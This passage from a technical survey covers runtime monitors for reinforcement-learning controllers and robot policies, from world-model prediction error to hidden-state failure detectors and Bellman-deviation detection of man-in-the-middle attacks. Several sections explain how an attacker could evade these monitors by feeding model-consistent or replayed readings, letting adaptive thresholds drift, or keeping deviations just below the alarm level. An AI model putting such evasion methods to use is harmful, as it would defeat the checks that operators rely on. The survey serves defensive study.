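and does the same for the reward. After the first step, the actions in the prediction are the policy's responses to predicted states, which may differ from the actions it really takes. The error therefore tests a closed-loop relation. With a policy that acts partly at random, it could grow even when the plant is healthy.

In one simulation, a two-legged figure walked normally for 500 steps, and the smoothed error stayed at or below about 2. Domberg and Schildbach then increased gravity by 50%. The figure dropped to its knees and kept falling as it tried to get up. Each fall raised the error, and the reward error rose too.

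In another simulation, a robot arm picked up a ball and held it at a target. At step 480, Domberg and Schildbach tripled the gear ratio of the elbow, which made the joint turn further for the same command. They class this as a change in the robot's local geometry. The smoothed error rose from about 0.4 to 1.0, and the reward error rose sharply. But the smoothed error had already peaked at about 1.5 during the pick-up, when nothing was wrong, so any fixed threshold low enough to catch the elbow fault would have raised a false alarm then. Comparing each value with the normal value at the same time step, as Mittag and colleagues do, might solve this for a task that always starts the same way, but a waterworks that runs all year has no such starting point.

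The method also works with camera images. When a force pushed a simulated lunar lander off course, the difference between the predicted and actual images showed where the unexpected movement happened.

For the physical test, a 600 g quadcopter flew to the corners of a 1 m² square in turn. In simulation, the error stayed below 0.25 until a sudden force at step 240 pushed it above 0.5. In the laboratory, Domberg and Schildbach hit the drone with a broomstick at about step 205. The error peaked clearly, but it also fluctuated more in normal flight than in simulation. In both cases, the error returned to its earlier level once the drone regained its balance.

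Domberg and Schildbach's experiments show that a world model's error can respond to a broomstick or a faulty joint. They propose an emergency stop when the error passes a threshold, but they give no value for the threshold and report no false alarm rate. They also say that the average error did not separate some changes from noise.

In a follow-up, *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) compute a rolling mean and standard deviation of the observation and reward errors, and count any error more than three standard deviations from the mean as a change. If the errors followed a bell curve, 0.27% of normal steps would cross that threshold, which is about three steps a minute for each of the two errors at their model car's 20 steps per second. Their alarm starts a round of retraining instead of an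 emergency stop, so a false alarm does less harm.

The system detected both a weakened joint in the simulated walker and slowed leg motors in a simulated four-legged robot. It also reacted when the policy moved from a simulator to a real one-tenth-scale car. The observation error rose sharply at once, and the reward fell soon afterwards.

Then Domberg and Schildbach put socks on the car's rear wheels to reduce their grip. The car sometimes spun in corners and the reward fell by about 20%, but the average observation error barely changed. The error in the car's rate of rotation had a clear peak, but averaging over all the variables diluted it. If a monitor averages 20 variables with similar errors and one error grows tenfold, the average rises by only 45%. SAVIOR avoids this problem by keeping a separate sum for each sensor.

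The sock experiment also weakens an assumption behind the method. Domberg and Schildbach argue that a large prediction error indicates that the policy is unreliable, because the policy and the world model learned from the same data. With the socks on, the policy performed poorly while the average error stayed low. Conversely, the quadcopter seems to have climbed more slowly than its simulated counterpart, which caused a lasting error in vertical speed, yet it kept flying its course.

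### Slow changes

A one-step model starts each prediction from the latest reading, so a level sensor that drifts by 0.1 cm a minute adds only 0.1 cm to each error. When a model predicts 16 minutes ahead from a single reading, the error grows with the drift and averages 0.85 cm over those minutes.

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, found this effect in an early benchmark with seven simulated tasks and eight types of anomaly, from failed sensors to altered gravity. Their recurrent networks predicted from past observations without the action. One-step predictions did poorly on sensor drift, and predictions 10 or 20 steps ahead did much better. The longer horizons were worse at detecting a sensor that suddenly went to zero, so a monitor may need both. (Their results table gives perfect one-step scores for sensor faults as a group on three of the tasks, which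 is hard to reconcile with the poor results for drift.)

In their benchmark, an ensemble of five networks also did better than a single network on all seven tasks. On a walking robot, for example, it raised the AUC from 0.78 to 0.85. But the detectors raised alarms on roughly 10% of normal steps, and Danesh and Fern say that practical use would require a rate lower by orders of magnitude.

Gradual wear is still difficult for newer detectors. When Mittag and colleagues gradually changed the lunar lander's dynamics over 200 steps, PEDM had the highest AUC of the 15 detectors, 0.73. Their own detector scored 0.72, down from 0.81 when the same type of change was abrupt.

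A value function can accumulate small discrepancies over a much longer period. In reinforcement learning, it normally predicts future reward. Zhang, Veeriah and Whiteson (2020), in *Learning Retrospective Knowledge with Reverse Reinforcement Learning*, reversed it to estimate what should already have happened. Their example is a tiny drone that moves around a ring of four locations, one of which is a charging station. A clockwise move uses 2% of the battery and an anticlockwise move uses 1%. The drone keeps a running total

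$$\bar G_t = R_t + \gamma(S_{t-1})\,\bar G_{t-1} ,$$

where $R_t$ is the energy used in the latest move and $\gamma$ is 0 at the charging station and 1 elsewhere, so that charging resets the total. The reverse value function gives the total to expect at each location. The location just clockwise of the charger is one clockwise move or three anticlockwise moves away, so a drone found there should have used about 2% or 3%, depending on its usual direction. A large deviation suggests a fault, and checking for one requires no record of the journey.

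Zhang and colleagues learned the whole distribution of this total. Their estimated probability of an anomaly rose when the drone began to favour the wrong direction or use extra energy. On a simulated robot arm, the probability was already high in normal operation because the total varied so much. They say that simple heuristics would do better on both tasks and present the method as a proof of concept. The expected total also depends on the route the policy prefers, so it is a closed-loop relation that engineers have to relearn for each new policy.

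Adaptive monitors have more trouble with slow changes. If the threshold follows a rolling mean, as in Domberg and Schildbach's follow-up, a slow enough drift raises the threshold along with the error. After an alarm, their system retrains the world model and the policy using only data from after the change. The real car's behaviour took about eight minutes to stabilise after the move from the simulator. An attacker who kept up a false signal for long enough could presumably teach the model to treat it as normal. A frozen copy of the original model would preserve a fixed reference, but it would keep raising alarms after a legitimate change.

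### False data that fit the model

Some false readings match the model's predictions from the start. Mittag and colleagues replaced each observation with one from up to ten steps earlier, as a slow communication link might. Their detector's AUC was only about 0.68 on the two tasks where they tested this, because a slightly old observation still looks plausible. Recorded data replayed by an intruder would also look plausible.

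An attacker with a copy of the dynamics model can also report the model's predictions as sensor readings. Suppose the attacker blocks the tank's inlet valve. When the controller commands the valve to open, the false readings rise by exactly the predicted amount, so the residual stays at zero while the tank empties. An independent sensor, like the tachometers in MARS, helps here, but a more accurate model doesn't. The experiments by Mittag, Domberg, Danesh and their colleagues used faults and disturbances but no attacker who adapts to the monitor, so they don't show how much harm such an attacker could do.

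Compression can also hide problems. Domberg and Schildbach rely on autoencoders tending to reconstruct unfamiliar data badly, but Mittag and colleagues caution that a highly expressive autoencoder may reconstruct some of it well. If the encoder gives two different scenes the same code, comparing latent states cannot tell them apart. Domberg and Schildbach reduce this risk by decoding the predictions and comparing them with the real observations, but a small, important object may still make little difference to an error averaged over all the pixels.

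Attackers can change an image very slightly to alter the policy's action. In 2017, Lin and colleagues proposed a defence called visual foresight and tested it on Atari games. A model predicts the current frame from earlier frames and actions. The policy processes both the predicted frame and the received one, and the monitor raises an alarm if the resulting action probabilities differ too much. This can expose altered images that would fool an exact copy of the policy. However, visual foresight depends on the earlier frames being genuine, so an attacker who alters every frame may corrupt the prediction as well.

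The same check could work on the tank. Suppose a policy opens the valve whenever the level is below 40 cm, the model predicts 39.9 cm, and an intruder reports 40.1 cm. The 0.2 cm residual is within normal noise, but the policy would open the valve at the predicted level and shut it at the reported one. Ordinary sensor noise would cause the same disagreement near 40 cm. Accepting either command there, as SCADMAN does, would avoid those false alarms but also let the attack through.

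## Can a monitor watch what the policy sees and computes?

When Domberg and Schildbach put socks on their model car's rear wheels, the policy drove worse, but the dynamics model's average error barely changed. A monitor that watches the policy instead of the plant might detect this kind of problem by checking how familiar the policy's inputs are, how consistent its planned actions are, and whether its internal signals resemble those from earlier failures.

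Most of this research is on robot arms that learned to imitate people. Their main input is camera images, and the monitor is usually meant to warn that the robot is about to fail its task. Researchers therefore tend to count whole runs, each one attempt at the task. A false positive is a successful run in which the alarm sounded at any point.

### How familiar is the input?

A monitor can use reconstruction error to measure how familiar an image is. An autoencoder trained on images of normal operation reconstructs each new image $I_t$ as $\hat I_t$, and the monitor raises an alarm if the error $\|I_t - \hat I_t\|$ is too large. Unlike a dynamics model, the autoencoder doesn't predict the next image. Mittag and colleagues' caution about highly expressive autoencoders applies here too.

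Another measure is the distance to stored examples. A network $f$ summarises each image as a list of numbers, $z = f(I)$, called an embedding. The monitor stores the embeddings $z_1, \dots, z_n$ of normal images and computes how far the current one is from its nearest neighbour:

$$d_t = \min_k \|f(I_t) - z_k\| .$$

It raises an alarm if $d_t$ exceeds a threshold.

The same rule works on ordinary readings. Suppose the monitor for the example tank's policy divides the level by 10 cm and the electricity price by 5 cents so that both count about equally. A stored input of 30 cm and 5 cents becomes the point (3, 1). A new input of 32 cm and 6 cents becomes (3.2, 1.2), which is only 0.28 away. An input of 30 cm and −5 cents becomes (3, −1), which is 2 away. If no other stored point is closer, a threshold of 1 flags it. A copy of the policy and the mass balance both missed the danger of a negative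 price. The distance shows that training never covered the situation, but it doesn't show that the policy's response is bad.

Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, applied the nearest-neighbour rule to a robot arm that reaches for a door handle. They preferred it to reconstruction because it is easier to extend to new tasks. They collected 3,700 normal images from a camera on the robot's wrist, some of them while steering the arm by hand. They then fine-tuned an image network on these images with DINO, which trains a network without labels to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same image. The network converts each image into an embedding of 2,048 numbers.

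To set the threshold, they labelled another 692 images. A fifth of these were anomalous because a hand or an object blocked the view or the arm had strayed from its path. They tried each image's distance as the threshold and kept the one with the best F1 score. They say that normal images alone would, in principle, be enough to set it.

On 467 new images, the detector caught 82% of the anomalous ones, and 74% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply about 28 false alarms on 371 normal images, a false positive rate of 7.5%. At 15 images a second, that would be about one false alarm per second of normal operation. Many came from images blurred by the robot's own motion. The detector also missed a collision between the gripper and the handle, presumably because the view looked much like a normal approach.

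An alarm started a recovery procedure. The robot paused for four or five seconds, then shifted its arm by about 2 cm if the anomaly persisted, and finally returned to a promising starting position and tried again. In 20 trials with staged anomalies, the success rate rose from 0% without the monitor to 75% with it. This improvement is not due to detection alone, because the recovery procedure also gives the robot repeated attempts. Even without anomalies, the policy had succeeded in only 16 of 25 runs. Returning to a new starting position led to success nine times, compared with three times each for pausing and shifting. A comparison with a robot that restarted periodically would have helped separate the effect of detection from that of repeated attempts.

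Santhanam's team also tested the monitor on Octo, a pretrained general-purpose policy, which had to put a ball into a bowl. Octo succeeded in 14 of 25 runs under normal conditions, 12 with anomalies but no monitor, and 15 with both. The three-run difference with the monitor could easily be chance. The team measured how often the robot succeeded but not how long before a failure the alarm sounded.

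### Do successive plans agree?

Many imitation policies are generative: they sample their actions from a learned distribution. A diffusion policy, for example, starts with random numbers and refines them step by step into a sequence of actions. Given the same image twice, it may pass an obstacle on the left once and on the right the next time, and both may be fine. This randomness makes it harder to check a policy against a copy, but a monitor can also measure it.

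*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced Sentinel, a monitor that checks whether a policy's successive plans agree. At step $t$ the policy plans $h$ actions, carries out the first $k$, then makes a new plan. If $h$ is 16 and $k$ is 8, the last eight actions of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. A working policy should plan roughly the same actions for those moments both times.

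Because two single samples may differ by chance, the monitor samples a batch of plans each time and compares the batches. Let $\bar\pi_t$ be the old distribution over the shared actions and $\tilde\pi_{t+k}$ the new one. Sentinel's consistency score, called STAC, adds up the distances between them since the start of the run:

$$\eta_t = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} D\big(\bar\pi_{ik},\, \tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}\big), \qquad t = jk .$$

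One suitable distance is the maximum mean discrepancy. It uses a similarity function $\kappa$ that is 1 for identical action sequences and near 0 for very different ones. With $a, a'$ drawn from the old distribution and $b, b'$ from the new one,

$$D^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\kappa(a,a') + \mathbb{E}\,\kappa(b,b') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\kappa(a,b) .$$

If the two distributions are the same, the terms cancel and the distance is zero. If the new plans look nothing like the old ones, the last term is close to zero, so the distance is large.

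To illustrate the score with a simpler distance, suppose a robot has to pass an obstacle, and the distance is the change in the share of sampled plans that go left.

| Run | Share of plans going left at three successive steps | Distances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 90%, 95%, 100% | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Late choice | 50%, 100%, 100% | 0.50, 0 | 0.50 |
| Erratic | 90%, 20%, 85% | 0.70, 0.65 | 1.35 |

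A threshold of 0.6 catches only the erratic run, in which the robot may well hit the obstacle. The late choice is harmless but uses almost all of the allowance.

Agia's team set the alarm threshold from the final scores of successful runs. If the threshold is the 95th percentile of those scores, at most about 5% of similar successful runs should trigger an alarm. Unlike the cumulative sum in SAVIOR, the score is not reduced by an allowance, so it grows even in normal runs. An erratic run therefore triggers the alarm only after accumulating more inconsistency than almost any successful run does from start to finish, so the alarm tends to come late.

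A policy can also fail without being erratic. It may stop moving, or confidently put an object in the wrong place, while its plans still agree. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a later account of Sentinel, therefore presents as a hypothesis that large distances correlate with failure later in the run. For consistent failures, Sentinel has a second detector, a vision-language model that classifies the run as fine or failing. It receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, which Agia and colleagues consider acceptable because a stalled robot is less urgent than an erratic one.

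Sentinel raises an alarm if either detector does. It needs only successful runs and the task description. Agia's team report that it caught over 97% of the failures of diffusion policies on simulated and real mobile robots. It caught 18% more failures than either detector alone, but it also raises the false alarms of both.

### Are inputs or actions more informative?

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares STAC with eight other scores, which use the policy's inputs, its planned actions or both. Its framework, FAIL-Detect, needs only successful examples. It reduces each time step to a single score and compares that score with a threshold that varies during the run.

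Their own score, logpZO, uses only the policy's inputs. They train a network called a normalizing flow to turn observations from successful runs into noise with a bell-shaped distribution. An unfamiliar observation $O_t$ tends to produce a longer noise vector $Z$ than a familiar one does. Since the density of the noise is proportional to $\exp(-\tfrac12\|Z\|^2)$, the score is $\|Z\|^2$. In two dimensions, $Z = (0.5, -1)$ scores 1.25 and $Z = (3, 2)$ scores 13.

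The next-best score was random network distillation, or RND. It trains a network $f$ on data from successful runs to match the output of a network $g$, whose random parameters never change. The score is the squared difference between their outputs. It is small on familiar data and usually larger on unfamiliar data, where $f$ was not trained to match $g$. Xu's team gave RND both the observation and the planned actions.

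The simulated tests covered four tasks, including putting a square part on a peg and passing a hammer from one arm to the other. Each task had a normal version and one in which the camera moved up by 10 cm during the run. With two measures of accuracy, that made 16 comparisons. LogpZO ranked in the top three in 11 of them, RND in 10 and STAC in 9. STAC ranked first in four, and logpZO in nine or ten (the paper gives both numbers).

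STAC and logpZO differ more clearly in speed than in accuracy. STAC's alarms usually came later than the average successful run took to finish, when a warning is of little use. STAC also needed 256 sampled plans and 1.45 seconds of computing per time step, compared with about 0.04 seconds for logpZO. This was too slow for the tests on real robots, which used two arms to fold a towel or clean up a spill.

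With the best score chosen for each setting, balanced accuracy was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. An operator who has to choose one score in advance would do somewhat worse. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught (the TPR) and the share of successful runs without an alarm, so 76% could mean, for example, that the monitor catches 76% of failures and raises a false alarm in 24% of successful runs.

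Xu and colleagues measure detection time from the start of the run, so their figures don't give the lead time before a failure. Their examples suggest it is short. In one, the alarm sounded as the square part slipped out of the gripper, and in another, it sounded as the arms dropped the hammer. They also found that the learned scores sometimes depended mainly on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, and made little use of the images.

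### Requiring two warning signs

A monitor can also combine inputs and actions. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, which predicts a failure only if the inputs are unfamiliar and the planned actions are uncertain. Like FAIL-Detect, it needs only successful runs.

For the inputs, it applies RND to the embeddings that the policy computes from its camera images. Differences between embeddings are more likely to matter to the policy than differences between images, some of which may not affect it at all. Reusing the policy's trained encoder also means that a few successful runs are enough.

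FIPER measures the entropy of the policy's planned actions. At each step, it samples a batch of plans and sorts the actions planned for each future moment into bins. If a share $p_i$ of the samples falls into bin $i$, the estimated entropy for that moment is $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. FIPER adds up these estimates over all moments in the plan.

Entropy works better than variance when there are several good ways to do a task. Suppose that at one future moment, four sampled plans put the gripper 10 cm to the left of an obstacle and four put it 10 cm to the right. The variance is 100 cm², but the samples fill only two 2 cm bins, so the entropy is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If the eight samples are instead spread evenly from 7 cm on the left to 7 cm on the right, the variance drops to 21 cm², although several of these plans would probably hit the obstacle. The entropy rises to $\log 8 \approx 2.08$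 because the samples now fill eight bins. Like variance, STAC tends to raise a false alarm when a policy is choosing between left and right.

FIPER sums each score over a short window, so that a brief anomaly has little effect, and raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds. It therefore can't raise alarms more often than either score would alone. Römer and colleagues tested it in five simulated and real environments, on diffusion policies and similar flow-matching policies. They report that it was more accurate and gave earlier warnings than existing methods, and that it better distinguished real failures from unfamiliar situations the policy could handle.

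FIPER requires both signs, so it can't catch a confident mistake. If a policy in an unfamiliar scene commits firmly to the wrong plan, the entropy stays low. The tank policy that shuts its valve at a negative price is an extreme case, because it is deterministic and its entropy is always zero. Only FIPER's input check would work there.

### Can hidden states reveal a coming failure?

A vision-language-action model is a large network that takes camera images, the robot's state and an instruction such as "close the drawer", and outputs a sequence of actions. These models are meant to carry out tasks they were never trained on, so a monitor that treated everything unfamiliar as a failure would keep interrupting them. *SAFE* (2025) reports that they typically succeed in 80 to 90% of runs on familiar tasks and 30 to 60% on new ones.

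*SAFE* instead describes a detector that learns what failure looks like inside the network. At each step, it takes the hidden states, which are the numbers in the model's final layer before it turns them into an action, and condenses them into one vector $e_t$. A small network $g$ then converts each vector into a number, and a function $\sigma$ squeezes this into the range from 0 to 1. The failure score is the sum so far:

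$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big) .$$

Training pushes the score up in failed runs and down in successful ones. It needs examples of both, but only one label per run, so nobody has to mark when a run went wrong. A second version uses an LSTM, which can account for the order of the hidden states. Either version adds less than a millisecond per step.

The idea came from plotting the hidden states of the π0-FAST model on ten simulated household tasks. States from failed runs of different tasks fell in the same region of the plot. In one run, the states entered that region when the robot dropped a pot.

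The tests used OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST in simulation, and π0-FAST on a real robot arm. The real arm attempted 13 tasks, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each. The tests always held some tasks back from training. In simulation, a failed run lasts until the time limit while a successful one ends early, so a detector that only counted time would have looked perfect. The evaluation therefore cut all simulated runs of a task to the same length.

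The table gives each detector's AUC for ranking failed runs above successful ones.

| Detector | Simulation, familiar tasks | Simulation, new tasks | Real robot, familiar tasks | Real robot, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, summed score | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| *SAFE*, LSTM | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| LogpZO | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
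| RND | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| STAC, 10 samples | 0.63 | 0.65 | – | – |
| STAC, one sample | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

The nearest-neighbour detector compares each hidden state with stored states from successful and failed runs. Its score is the distance to the successful states minus the distance to the failed ones. It does about as well as the trained detectors on familiar simulated tasks and only slightly worse on new ones, so the benefit seems to come more from having the hidden states and failed runs than from the network that processes them.

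The comparison is not entirely fair to the other methods. STAC had 10 samples instead of the usual 256, because large models take too long to produce more. Its averages leave out OpenVLA, which plans only one action at a time, so it has no overlapping plans to compare. LogpZO and RND had to work on hidden states, which Xu's team had not designed them for.

The weakest result, on new tasks with a real robot, matters most for practical use. The best AUC there was 0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.06 across different choices of held-back tasks. The failed and successful runs also no longer formed separate regions when plotted. *SAFE* suggests that the real tasks were more varied and their failures had less in common.

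To measure lead time, a person watched videos of the failed simulated runs and marked when they would have stepped in. The detector often raised its alarm before then. For π0-FAST in simulation, it predicted 40% of the failures after the first time step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so these predictions must have come from the scene and the instruction. An operator could still use such a prediction to refuse the task, but it is closer to an estimate of the task's difficulty than to fault detection. Some of the marked moments are also late, because a robot that keeps trying to grasp an object may look fine until time runs out.

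This approach needs failed runs, which limits where it can be used. A laboratory can let a robot arm fail 390 times, but a waterworks can't cause hundreds of overflows and would have to simulate them. The detector is also specific to one network. Different models arrange their hidden states differently, so engineers would probably have to collect new runs and train a new detector after each substantial update of the policy. If the policy never stops learning, its hidden states could gradually stop meaning what they meant when the detector was trained.

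### Is an unfamiliar input a wrong action?

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2023), Guérin and colleagues argue against treating unfamiliar inputs as a stand-in for errors. A network may handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly and fail on some familiar ones, so an OOD detector is at best a rough guide to mistakes. They propose that a monitor should look for inputs outside the model's scope, meaning those on which the monitored network gives a wrong output, whether or not they resemble the training data.

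The robots provide examples of both kinds. Xu's towel-cleaning policy was trained only with white and grey towels but sometimes succeeded with a green one. When thresholds were set from normal runs, most detectors did worse on the real robots in such changed conditions, and some marked almost every successful run as a failure. Xu's team say that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm. The collision with the door handle is an example of the opposite case, because the robot failed although the image looked familiar.

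Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, accept the objection but keep OOD detection as one of three complementary checks:

- An operating-domain monitor checks whether the system is in the conditions its engineers intended, such as an aircraft's permitted range of approach angles.
- An OOD monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data, and uses nothing but the input and related measurements.
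- An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs of error in the network's internal features or outputs.

By this definition, STAC and the hidden-state detector are out-of-model-scope monitors, and their designers should judge them by how many failures they catch. Many methods that researchers call OOD detectors, including those that use a network's embeddings, are also in this group.

Dario's team tested the scheme on a network that finds the runway in images taken during a landing. This is a perception network rather than a control policy, but the same question applies. The operating-domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles. The OOD monitor measured four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges. It rejected images with an extreme value for any of these. The out-of-model-scope monitor stored the ranges of the network's internal features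 during correct detections, and rejected images whose features fell outside them.

On 2,212 ordinary test images, the network was wrong on 20.2%. Dario and colleagues report what share of all images each monitor rejected rightly and wrongly. Dividing these by the shares of wrong and correct outputs gives the TPR and FPR:

| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected (TPR) | Correct outputs rejected (FPR) |
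|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | 23% | 20% |
| OOD | 20% | 19% |
| Out of model scope | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would have equal rates in both columns, and the OOD monitor was barely better than that. Only the monitor that used the network's internal features was clearly better than chance. Dario's team take the nearly additive gains of the three monitors as evidence that they complement one another, but adding random rejections would also catch more errors. Together, the three monitors rejected 41% of all images and caught 48% of the errors, while random rejection at the same rate would have caught 41%. These results support Guérin's objection more strongly than they support combining the monitors. The operating-domain monitor can still be justified because nobody should rely on the network outside the conditions it was built for.

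The OOD monitor looked much better on images with added blur, fog, noise or brightness. At medium noise, it caught every error, but it did so by rejecting every image, including the 40% that the network still got right. In light fog, it rejected 37% of the images the network got wrong and 41% of those it got right, which is slightly worse than chance. Rejecting all heavily corrupted images may be sensible for an aircraft with a pilot who can take over, and Dario and colleagues argue that such conditions are rare enough to make this acceptable.

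Monitoring internal features also has limits. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of the images, and the out-of-model-scope monitor rejected only 6% of those errors but 46% of the correct outputs. One likely reason is that the monitor examines the features of each runway the network reports, so it has nothing to examine when noise makes the network miss the runway. This supports the recommendation by Dario's team to use an input monitor first to remove badly corrupted images, then a feature monitor to look for errors among the rest.

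The OOD monitor in this experiment was deliberately simple, and a better one might have found more errors. The objection is also more complicated for control policies, because one wrong action need not ruin a run. A robot that misses a grasp can try again, but a series of individually minor errors can put it in a state it can't recover from. FIPER's windows and the summed scores of STAC and SAFE are meant to account for this.

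### What happens under attack?

None of the tests above includes a deliberate attack on the sensors or the network. Santhanam's team call some of their disturbances adversarial, but they mean a person covering the camera or moving the bowl. Xu's team bumped a simulated camera and pulled on a towel. The hidden-state detector was tested on predicting the ordinary failures of imperfect policies. Dario's team list adversarial attacks, tiny changes to an image designed to mislead a network, as a known cause of errors on familiar-looking inputs. They assign these attacks to the out-of-model-scope monitor but test it only on ordinary and corrupted images.

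How well these monitors would detect an attack is therefore partly guesswork. A crude attack, such as pointing a laser at the camera, would probably make the input unfamiliar and set off a nearest-neighbour alarm. Tiny changes designed to make the policy act wrongly might leave the image close to its stored neighbours but still disturb the hidden states, in which case a feature monitor might detect them. An attacker who has the network's weights could try to design changes that also keep the hidden states in a normal range.

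Spoofing with realistic data is a more basic problem, and it defeats these monitors for the same reason it defeats a copy of the policy. An intruder who replays a recording of a successful robot run would produce familiar images, consistent plans and normal-looking hidden states. Detecting the false data still requires checking it against something outside the policy, such as the tank's mass balance.

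## What can be detected when the controller has no model of the plant?

A monitor that checks only the policy cannot detect replayed sensor readings, so a monitor needs some knowledge of the plant to check the readings against. The hardest case is a man-in-the-middle attack when the monitor has no such knowledge. The attacker sits between the controller and the plant, replaces every sensor reading, and sends the plant different commands. The controller learned by model-free reinforcement learning, which finds good commands by trial and error without building a model of the plant, and nobody has written down a mass balance or trained a dynamics model.

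*Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) shows that a controller with no model of the plant may still be able to check the readings it receives against its own estimates of future reward.

### What a value function records

Let $r$ be the reward for one step and $\gamma$ a discount factor between 0 and 1, so that a reward one step later counts only $\gamma$ times as much. The value $Q^*(x,u)$ is the total discounted reward to expect after command $u$ in state $x$, if the controller acts as well as possible from then on. $V^*(x)$ is the value of the best command in that state. The Bellman equation relates the value of one state to the values of the states that may follow it:

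$$Q^*(x,u) = \sum_{x'} p(x' \mid x,u)\,\big(r(x,u,x') + \gamma V^*(x')\big), \qquad V^*(x) = \max_u Q^*(x,u).$$

Suppose the level in the example tank is either normal or low, and demand varies at random. After a minute at the normal level, the level is still normal with probability 0.9. From the low level, it returns to normal with probability 0.5. A minute that ends at the normal level earns 10 points, any other minute earns nothing, and $\gamma = 0.5$. To keep the arithmetic short, let the controller have only one command in each state, so that $Q^* = V^*$. Then

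$$\begin{aligned} V_{\text{normal}} &= 0.9\,(10 + 0.5\,V_{\text{normal}}) + 0.1\,(0.5\,V_{\text{low}}), \\ V_{\text{low}} &= 0.5\,(10 + 0.5\,V_{\text{normal}}) + 0.5\,(0.5\,V_{\text{low}}), \end{aligned}$$

which gives values of 17.5 and 12.5.

A model-free algorithm such as Q-learning never estimates the probabilities 0.9 and 0.5. After each step, it moves its estimate $\hat Q(x,u)$ a little towards $r + \gamma \hat V(x')$, and over many steps the estimate settles near $Q^*$. The learned values still depend on the probabilities, because 17.5 is correct only if a normal level stays normal nine times out of ten. If an attacker's false readings change that proportion, the readings no longer fit the values the controller learned.

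### Bellman Deviation Detection

Rani and Franceschetti's detector tests this fit as follows:

1. After each step, it computes the deviation $d = \hat Q(x,u) - r - \gamma \hat V(x')$ from the reported states.
2. It keeps a separate running average $\bar d(x,u)$ for each combination of state and command.
3. It ignores combinations that have occurred too rarely for their average to have settled.
4. It raises an alarm if the largest remaining average, in absolute value, exceeds $(1+\gamma)\,\bar\epsilon$, where $\bar\epsilon$ is an upper bound on the error in $\hat Q$.

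Suppose the tank's controller has learned values of 17.9 and 12.2 instead of 17.5 and 12.5, and its designers know the error is at most 0.5. The alarm threshold is then $1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. Two attackers have listened to the plant and generate false readings from their own estimates of its behaviour. The careless attacker estimates that the next level is normal with probability 0.7 after a normal level and 0.8 after a low one. The careful attacker estimates these probabilities as 0.88 and 0.53.

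| | Starting from normal | Starting from low |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation if the next reading is normal | −1.05 | −6.75 |
| Deviation if the next reading is low | 11.80 | 6.10 |
| Long-run average without an attack | 0.24 | −0.33 |
| Long-run average, careless attacker | 2.81 | −4.18 |
| Long-run average, careful attacker | 0.49 | −0.71 |

The detector averages deviations because single deviations are large even on a healthy plant. This detects the careless attacker in both states, but the careful attacker keeps the average just below the threshold.

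### The information advantage

If $\hat Q$ were exact and the readings genuine, every average would tend to zero by the Bellman equation. An error of up to $\bar\epsilon$ in $\hat Q(x,u)$ can shift an average by up to $\bar\epsilon$, and errors in the values of the next states can shift it by up to another $\gamma\bar\epsilon$. Without an attack, the averages therefore settle within $(1+\gamma)\bar\epsilon$ of zero.

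During an attack, the readings follow the attacker's estimated probabilities $\hat p$. This adds a drift to each average, and Rani and Franceschetti call the smallest of these drifts the minimum value drift:

$$\Phi_{\min} = \min_{x,u} \Big|\sum_{x'} \big(p(x' \mid x,u) - \hat p(x' \mid x,u)\big)\big(r(x,u,x') + \gamma V^*(x')\big)\Big| .$$

The careless attacker causes drifts of 2.5 and −3.75, so $\Phi_{\min}$ is 2.5. The careful one causes 0.25 and −0.375, so $\Phi_{\min}$ is 0.25. At worst, the controller's own errors cancel part of the drift, so the averages under attack are at least $\Phi_{\min} - (1+\gamma)\bar\epsilon$ in size. This lower limit is above the upper limit for a healthy plant exactly when

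$$\Phi_{\min} > 2\,(1+\gamma)\,\bar\epsilon .$$

This is the information advantage condition. It requires the attacker's model to misjudge the prospects after every command by more than twice the detector's tolerance. In the example, the right-hand side is 1.5, so the condition holds for the careless attacker but not the careful one.

The condition is sufficient because a threshold can separate two ranges that don't overlap. As the amount of data grows, the probability that the detector raises an alarm during an attack and raises no alarm otherwise tends to 1. Rani and Franceschetti also call the condition necessary, because if the ranges overlap, an average in the overlap could come from either a healthy plant or an attack. The condition is necessary only for this detector's guarantee. An attack that doesn't meet it may still trigger the alarm if the controller's errors add to the drift,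 or if the drift is large for some commands and small for others. The condition uses the minimum because the guarantee has to hold for whichever states and commands the policy visits.

*Secure Reinforcement Learning And The Detection Of Man-In-The-Middle Attacks* (Rani, 2023) describes an earlier version of the method, which set the alarm threshold using an estimate of the attacker's modelling error. A defender can hardly know that error. The newer threshold needs only a bound on the controller's own error, but the defender still has to know something about the attacker's model to tell whether the guarantee applies.

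### What the guarantee leaves out

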